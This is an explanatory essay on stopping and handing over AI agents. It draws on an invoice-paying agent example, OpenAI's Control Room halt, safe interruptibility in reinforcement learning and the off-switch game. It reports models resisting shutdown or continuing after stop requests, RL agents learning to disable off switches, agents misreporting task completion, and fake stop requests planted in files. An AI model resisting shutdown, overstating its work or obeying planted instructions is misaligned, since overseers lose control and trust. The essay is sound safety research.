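Actions that can't be reversed are a more serious danger. If RAC can't find a compensating action, it treats the original as having had no lasting effect. That is sensible for displaying a message on a screen, but RAC would treat an irreversible bank transfer the same way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) offers a safer rule. It sorts actions beforehand into those that software can reverse fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

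Even an action that is successfully reversed can do harm in the meantime. Li counts a refunded double payment as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. A company that pays a supplier twice may be short of cash until the refund arrives.

The agent may also lack the authority to reverse what it has done. The manager withdrew its permission to pay, and it isn't clear whether the agent may still ask for money back. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. That seems right here, because an agent that sent money to the wrong account could make another mistake when trying to recover it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offer any way to roll back an agent's actions, and none that measured how well this works after the agent's authority has lapsed.

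### A handover record that the receiver confirms

The colleague now has a log, the agent's keys and sole control of payments, but may still not know why the manager stopped the agent or what it had promised. A handover record should include both:

| Matter | State | What the colleague should do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1–46 and 48–120 | Paid and confirmed by the bank | Check that they went to the right accounts |
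| Invoice 47 | Paid into the wrong account | Ask for the money back, then pay the supplier |
| Invoice 121 | Sent at 10:19, no reply | Resend with the same key |
| Invoices 122–200 | Not started | Check the account details, then pay |
| Promise | The agent told one supplier to expect payment by Friday | Pay by Friday or warn the supplier |
| Reason for the stop | Some account details may be forged | Don't rely on details that changed recently |

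Software should build the list of payments from the log and the bank's records rather than from the agent's summary of its work. When agents in Li's trials duplicated an action, they reported that they had completed the task 90% of the time. They may not have known about the duplicates, in which case asking them to be more honest wouldn't have helped.

Promises are harder to find in a payment log. Mirsky and colleagues, who study systems of several agents, recommended a record of commitments in their November 2026 report, and such a record would help. They want a failure to lead to coordination with the people affected, not just another call to the model. If the colleague can't pay the supplier by Friday, software that tracks only payments might keep retrying, while software that also tracks the promise can prompt someone to call the supplier.

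Mirsky and colleagues add that connecting agents and tools doesn't settle who is responsible for each part of a job, or how the plan should change when somebody can't do their part. Their advice draws on older research into teamwork and adjustable autonomy. They don't report testing it on current agents, but the invoice example shows why it's needed, since even a perfect list of payments would leave the supplier waiting.

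The colleague should then confirm the record, much as a doctor using I-PASS restates the main points. The software could ask what the colleague will do about invoice 121, and transfer control only if they answer that they will resend it with the same key. Nobody can pay until then, but an hour's delay is usually acceptable. A moving car can't wait, so it needs a physical fallback.

### Pausing and taking over in Magentic-UI

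*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that lets a person work alongside a web-browsing agent. The user and agent first agree on a written plan. The user can pause the agent at any time and immediately take over its browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. The user sees a notice that they are in control and should tell the agent about any changes they make. The agent resumes when the user sends a message. The software also saves the agent's state periodically, so a session can continue later.

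Magentic-UI tries to catch irreversible actions before they happen. Its developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The software asks the user before any action labelled "always" and uses a language model to decide whether to ask before those labelled "sometimes".

In a test on 162 general-knowledge and research tasks, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model with extra information about each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, which shows that a little help can be valuable. The test does not show that people can take over smoothly, because the simulated user commented on plans and answered questions but never took control of the browser. The simulated user also supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks.

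Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the tool for three tasks at once. Some found it easy to return to a task, but two found it hard to tell what the agent had done while they were away, and two suggested adding a summary of each task's state. Several found that the agent didn't adopt their changes to its plan. The participants in a similar study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), all worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. People with less experience might find agents even harder to oversee.

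Four of the 12 participants in the study wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. This would be useful for collecting recipes, one of the tasks in the study, but rerunning an invoice task would pay suppliers again unless every payment had a unique key that allowed the payment system to detect duplicates.

Magentic-UI also relies on the user to report what they did while in control. If the colleague pays invoice 130 in the browser and forgets to mention it, the agent may pay it again. A shared log of both parties' payments would be safer.

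### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping AI models across the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

OpenAI's Control Room stops an agent by cutting off its access to the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because some computers keep temporary copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on Control Room until the service returns.

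This is a strong way to stop an agent because it doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it doesn't settle unfinished work. If a company used it on the invoice agent, which sends a payment every five seconds, the agent could send up to seven more payments before the halt took effect. The halt also wouldn't show whether the bank had received the payment for invoice 121. If the agent had already started a script to pay the remaining invoices, the script could pay all 79 after the model had stopped, because it would need no further output from the model.

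OpenAI built Control Room for research, not for paying suppliers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, says the company keeps models in isolated environments during research. Stopping a model there should leave less unfinished work in the outside world. An agent that handles real money needs both a reliable way to be stopped and a way to settle its payments.

Stopping everything when Control Room fails is probably right for potentially dangerous models. But a technical fault could then interrupt many jobs at arbitrary points, when nobody has prepared to take over. Whoever does take over might have only the logs to work from.

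### May an agent finish a step after losing authority?

Designers disagree about whether an agent should finish its current step after someone withdraws its authority. In many of today's kits it does so anyway, often because the software can't interrupt it. *Airlock* (2026) compares what several of them do:

| Software | What can continue after someone cancels or stops the work |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | The current message, and tools that the software can't interrupt |
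| Semantic Kernel | The current message, and agents that have already received messages |
| A2A, a protocol for communication between agents | Possibly the whole task, because it doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed |

The main reason to let an agent finish a step before it stops is that a half-finished step can do more harm than a completed one. Suppose paying an invoice means sending the money and then marking the invoice as paid in the company's accounts. If the agent stops in between, the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid, and somebody may pay it again.

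On the other hand, the manager withdrew permission because a payment had gone wrong, and whatever caused that might also affect the current step. A "step" could also mean one payment, all the payments to one supplier or the whole batch. If the agent decides which, it could keep paying for a long time after losing permission.

Much of this conflict disappears if the rules separate recording from acting. After the manager withdraws permission, the agent could still mark a completed payment in the accounts, write to the log and ask the bank about invoice 121, but it could not send or recover money. The colleague would do anything else necessary under their own authority.

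Some jobs need a few closing actions, such as rebooking a meeting room after cancelling the old booking. Designers can list these beforehand, set a time limit, and have the gate refuse everything else. Allowing these actions means the agent doesn't stop immediately, so the person withdrawing permission should be able to block them. If an attacker may have taken control of the agent, even its log entries may be untrustworthy.

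Whichever rule a designer chooses, the agent's reply that it has stopped isn't enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* looks for evidence that the work has ended, including any work the agent passed to others.

### Should independence return in stages?

A common view is that people should be able to withdraw an agent's independence at once but restore it gradually, because wrongly stopping an agent often does less harm than wrongly letting it continue. If the manager stops the agent unnecessarily, 79 suppliers may have to wait until the afternoon, but if the manager lets it keep using forged account details, the company may never get its money back.

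OpenAI did something similar after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI let smaller training runs and evaluations continue while its largest planned runs stayed on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. These examples don't show whether restoring work in stages prevented any harm.

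The invoice agent could first prepare payments for the colleague to approve, then pay small invoices to established suppliers alone, and later pay the rest. This limits the damage from another mistake, but a run of successes may be weaker evidence than it seems that the agent is reliable. Suppose it still gets one invoice in 50 wrong. The chance that it pays 20 in a row correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the chance that it pays all 79 correctly is about 20%. It would take 149 correct payments to bring the chance below 5%.

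It is therefore better to base each stage on evidence about the original fault. If the agent used forged details from an email, the manager should test it on more forged emails before restoring any permission to pay, because twenty ordinary invoices would hardly test for that fault.

Restoring the agent's permissions gradually adds a handover at each stage, and the colleague has to keep approving payments in the meantime. If the manager stopped the agent only because the bank was closed for maintenance, there is no fault to investigate, so the agent can have all its permissions back at once.

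Slow restoration can make people less willing to stop an agent. If restoring its permissions takes a week of approvals, a manager with only a vague suspicion may let it carry on. One remedy is to withdraw fewer permissions at first. For an agent that makes payments, the manager could block payments to accounts whose details have changed recently and let the agent pay everyone else while somebody investigates.

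## Can training make an agent seek or avoid interruption?

Stopping an agent can also change how it behaves later, if it learns from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Interrupting the program changes the rewards it receives, so it may learn from the interruptions as well as from its task.

### The robot that stays indoors

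*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1.0. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so that trip earns nothing. The average reward for going out is therefore 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

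The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, and the owner still wants the outdoor boxes most. If the operator had stopped fewer than 40% of the trips, the robot would still have earned more reward by going out.

Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way to avoid interruption. But if the robot had some action that made the operator less likely to stop it, trial and error would favour that action too. If a shutdown earned 1.2, the robot would instead learn to seek interruption by going out and waiting for rain. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of simple test environments, therefore calls for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

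Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The warehouse robot would still stop whenever the operator told it to, but it would keep rating outdoor work at 1.0.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a robot meets this definition depends partly on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules that keep a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the program receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s*′, and updates the entry. Q-learning uses

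*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · [*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

and Sarsa uses

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · [*r* + *γ* · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *α* sets how fast the estimate changes, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action *a*′ available in the new situation. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the robot takes next.

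Suppose a trip has two steps. Going out earns nothing by itself. Once outside, the robot either carries a box, which earns 1, or stops, which earns 0. An interruption forces it to stop. Let *α* be 0.1 and *γ* be 1, and suppose the robot rates going out at 1. After an interrupted trip, Q-learning uses the best action outside, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. Sarsa uses the forced stop, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the operator keeps stopping half the trips, Sarsa's estimate ends up around 0.5, and the robot stays in.

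Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change they call Safe Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

Neither rule helps if the robot treats the interruption as part of its surroundings. If its records show that it carried a box and earned nothing, it learns that carrying boxes is worth only 0.5:

| How the robot records an interruption | Q-learning's value for going out | Sarsa's | Safe Sarsa's |
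|---|---|---|---|
| As a different action, imposed from outside | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| As a carried box that earned nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantee also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. If an operator stopped every trip, the robot would never learn what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some stop commands while it is learning. In one version, after *n* visits to a situation, it ignores a command there with probability 1/√*n*, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. Ignoring stop commands may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for the emergency stop on a real machine.

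A safely interruptible agent also has no reason to prepare for an interruption, because it learns to act as if none will come. If the operator shuts the robot down at two o'clock every night, it won't put its box down at five to two. So an agent can meet Orseau and Armstrong's definition and still hand over its work badly. They want agents to prepare for scheduled interruptions, and think this may need a completely different solution.

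### Which kinds of learning ignore interruptions?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, find that a program's response to interruptions depends on the objective its learning satisfies in the long run. A program that simply searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward takes interruptions into account. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead attributes the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether a rule learns about the behaviour the agent is following (on-policy) or the best behaviour available (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt refute this explanation with "virtual Sarsa", which works much like Safe Sarsa and is on-policy, but ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

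Langlois and Everitt tested this in two small simulated worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or an evolutionary search avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

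The two results are linked because, in both worlds, something other than the agent's own choice determines some of its moves, so a learning rule that ignores the operator's interruptions also ignores damage the agent does to itself. A designer can sometimes avoid this by recording the whisky's effects as part of the surroundings and the operator's commands as overrides, but has to know beforehand which is which.

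### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

Agents can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. The cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to stay too close, even though Bob has never interrupted it, because the penalty is smaller than the loss from Adam's braking. Adam's brakes still work, but on a snowy day he may be afraid to use them.

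Giving each car a safely interruptible learning rule would not solve this. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, each earn 1 if they meet at the same door to lift a crate. B normally goes to the west door 90% of the time, so A learns that west is worth 0.9 and east 0.1. The operator then starts overriding half of B's choices and sending it east. West is now worth 0.45 to A and east is worth 0.55, so A switches to east. When the operator stops interfering, B goes back to choosing west 90% of the time, but A is still going east.

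El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents can avoid this if each one sees what all the others do and learns a value for every combination of actions. The value of "both go west" then stays at 1 no matter how often the operator sends B east. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten robots with two choices each already have 1,024.

Robots that learn only about their own actions need a signal whenever anyone interrupts any of them, so they can leave those steps out of their learning data. In the example, this returns A's value for west to 0.9. But the proof assumes that the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If the operator stops B whenever it starts to skid, deleting those steps removes every skid from the data, and the robots learn that the floor is never slippery.

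### Compensating an agent for the switch

A designer can change the rewards instead of the learning rule. In the warehouse, a reward of 1 for every interrupted trip would keep the value of going out at 1.0. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) shows that a corrective reward like this lets Sarsa learn the right values, and that Q-learning doesn't need one.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied compensation for agents that plan ahead to maximise a score called utility. Their agent has a normal goal, with utility *U*_N, and a shutdown goal, with utility *U*_S. Pressing a button switches it from the normal goal to the shutdown goal. If the agent expected 100 from continuing and 10 from shutting down, it would gain 90 by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down were worth 150, it would gain 50 by getting somebody to press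 it.

In a proposal called utility indifference, the designer removes both incentives by adding a correction *f* to the shutdown goal:

*f* = E[*U*_N, if nobody presses the button] − E[*U*_S, if somebody does]

E means the expected value, which the agent works out separately for each action it might take before the button is pressed or left alone. Here *f* is 100 − 10 = 90, so the agent expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed. If somebody presses it, the agent still shuts down, because the correction is the same whatever the agent does afterwards.

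Soares and colleagues found two faults in this proposal. One is that the agent has no reason to make sure that what it builds can be stopped. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop function raises the value of its normal work from 100 to 101. If somebody pressed the button, the machines would keep running, and the outcome would score −1,000 on the shutdown goal instead of 10. But the correction rises to 1,101 to make up for this, so the agent expects 101 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore leaves out the stop function, however bad the result would be.

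The other fault is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value without a press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent that amount after tails too. The device raises the agent's expected value by 5 without affecting the coin, and it causes the agent's shutdown half the time.

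Soares and colleagues thought better reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder. They also pointed out that somebody has to define a safe shutdown. An agent that lets go of a crane at once may endanger people nearby, while one that first dismantles its half-finished building may need to keep working for days. The 2019 reply *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this* reports a proof that an agent can meet all five of their requirements under certain boundary conditions, so the faults don't show that the problem is insoluble.

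### The off-switch game

A compensated agent is at best indifferent to the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for an agent to leave the decision to a person. Their robot aims to do what a person wants but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

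The action is worth *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. If *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A person who never makes mistakes allows every good action and stops every bad one. Waiting for that person's decision is therefore never worse than acting. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the decision gives the robot information it lacks.

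Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10. The table shows what the robot can expect from acting and from waiting:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

In this example, the robot has a reason to wait only if it is more likely than the person to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a slightly more capable person, who errs mainly when little is at stake, and find the same pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error.

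A robot that doesn't wait can still be well designed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A robot is dangerous when it is confident but wrong. A designer could make it less confident than its evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

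Uncertainty also doesn't help if the robot is wrong about what would resolve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question carefully, but still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them.

The result also depends on what the person can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason not to wait even for a perfectly rational person if the two have different information. For example, the warehouse robot may know that the rain has stopped, while the operator, in an office without windows, would still call it in. If the person sees everything the robot sees, the robot never loses anything by waiting. A good briefing therefore helps the person take over and also strengthens the agent's reason to let them decide.

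### Do these results apply to language-model agents?

Developers don't usually train language-model agents with Q-learning. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a common objective of maximising the expected reward for a whole response. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on one language model, describes training its agents with GRPO, a policy-gradient method with this kind of objective. The objective is much closer to Langlois and Everitt's search for the highest total reward than to Q-learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could be made so.

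The proofs for Q-learning also assume a limited number of situations that the agent visits repeatedly, but a language-model agent rarely sees the same text twice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee describes what a learner approaches in the limit, not how an arbitrary deployed agent behaves. The off-switch game assumes an agent that aims to satisfy a person's wishes and is sensibly uncertain about them, and ordinary training doesn't ensure either.

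Training doesn't necessarily make an agent resist interruption. If a developer stops some training runs at random and the agent can't affect when this happens, it gains nothing by trying. The risk arises when the agent can keep working after a written request to stop, and unfinished tasks score zero.

The developer could reward the agent for stopping, but the reward has to be balanced, as with the shutdown button. Suppose the agent completes 60% of its tasks and earns 1 for each. Training favours carrying on if stopping earns 0, and favours whatever leads people to stop the agent if stopping earns 1. The neutral reward is 0.6 on average, but it should be higher when the agent has nearly finished. A generous reward is safer if nothing the agent does can prompt a request to stop.

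Some evidence suggests that training matters. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The 2023 study used questionnaires, so it measured what models wrote about shutdown, not what they did. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference could make it stable, and concludes that no result yet settles the question.

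### What happens when someone tells a model to stop?

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models resisted in 88–95% of trials. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

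Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also cites a test by Google DeepMind researchers in which clearer instructions removed the resistance completely. Both are good reasons not to infer a drive for self-preservation. But a stop command that works only when carefully worded is still a problem, because a person in a hurry will probably just type "stop".

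In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested requests to stop across a much wider range of tasks. They took records of 150 programming tasks and sessions, inserted a request to stop at ten points in each, and asked seven models to continue from there. With six versions of the request, this made 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their trusted operator.

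Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. In smaller tests without the signature check, most did worse. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Obeyed a fake request, without it |
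|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the fake requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them, but it also kept working after 23% of the real ones. The check reduced that 23% to zero, so Fable 5's earlier refusals may have come mostly from reasonable doubt about who was asking.

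Doubt doesn't explain every case. In the recorded sessions of real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Across the three sets of tasks, the model wrote that the task should come first in 12–26% of failures, and that the work was nearly finished in 5–14%. When a request to stop said that the budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 treated it as a deadline, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These statements don't establish why a model carried on, and in about half of the failures on one set of tasks it gave no reason.

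*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an instruction is only one more thing for a model to weigh. A gate like the one for the invoice agent works however the model responds, so the model's cooperation matters most when somebody wants it to stop tidily.

Biyani and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show whether training on interrupted tasks caused any of this behaviour. A developer could test this by training copies of one model with and without interruptions, then giving each copy the same requests to stop.
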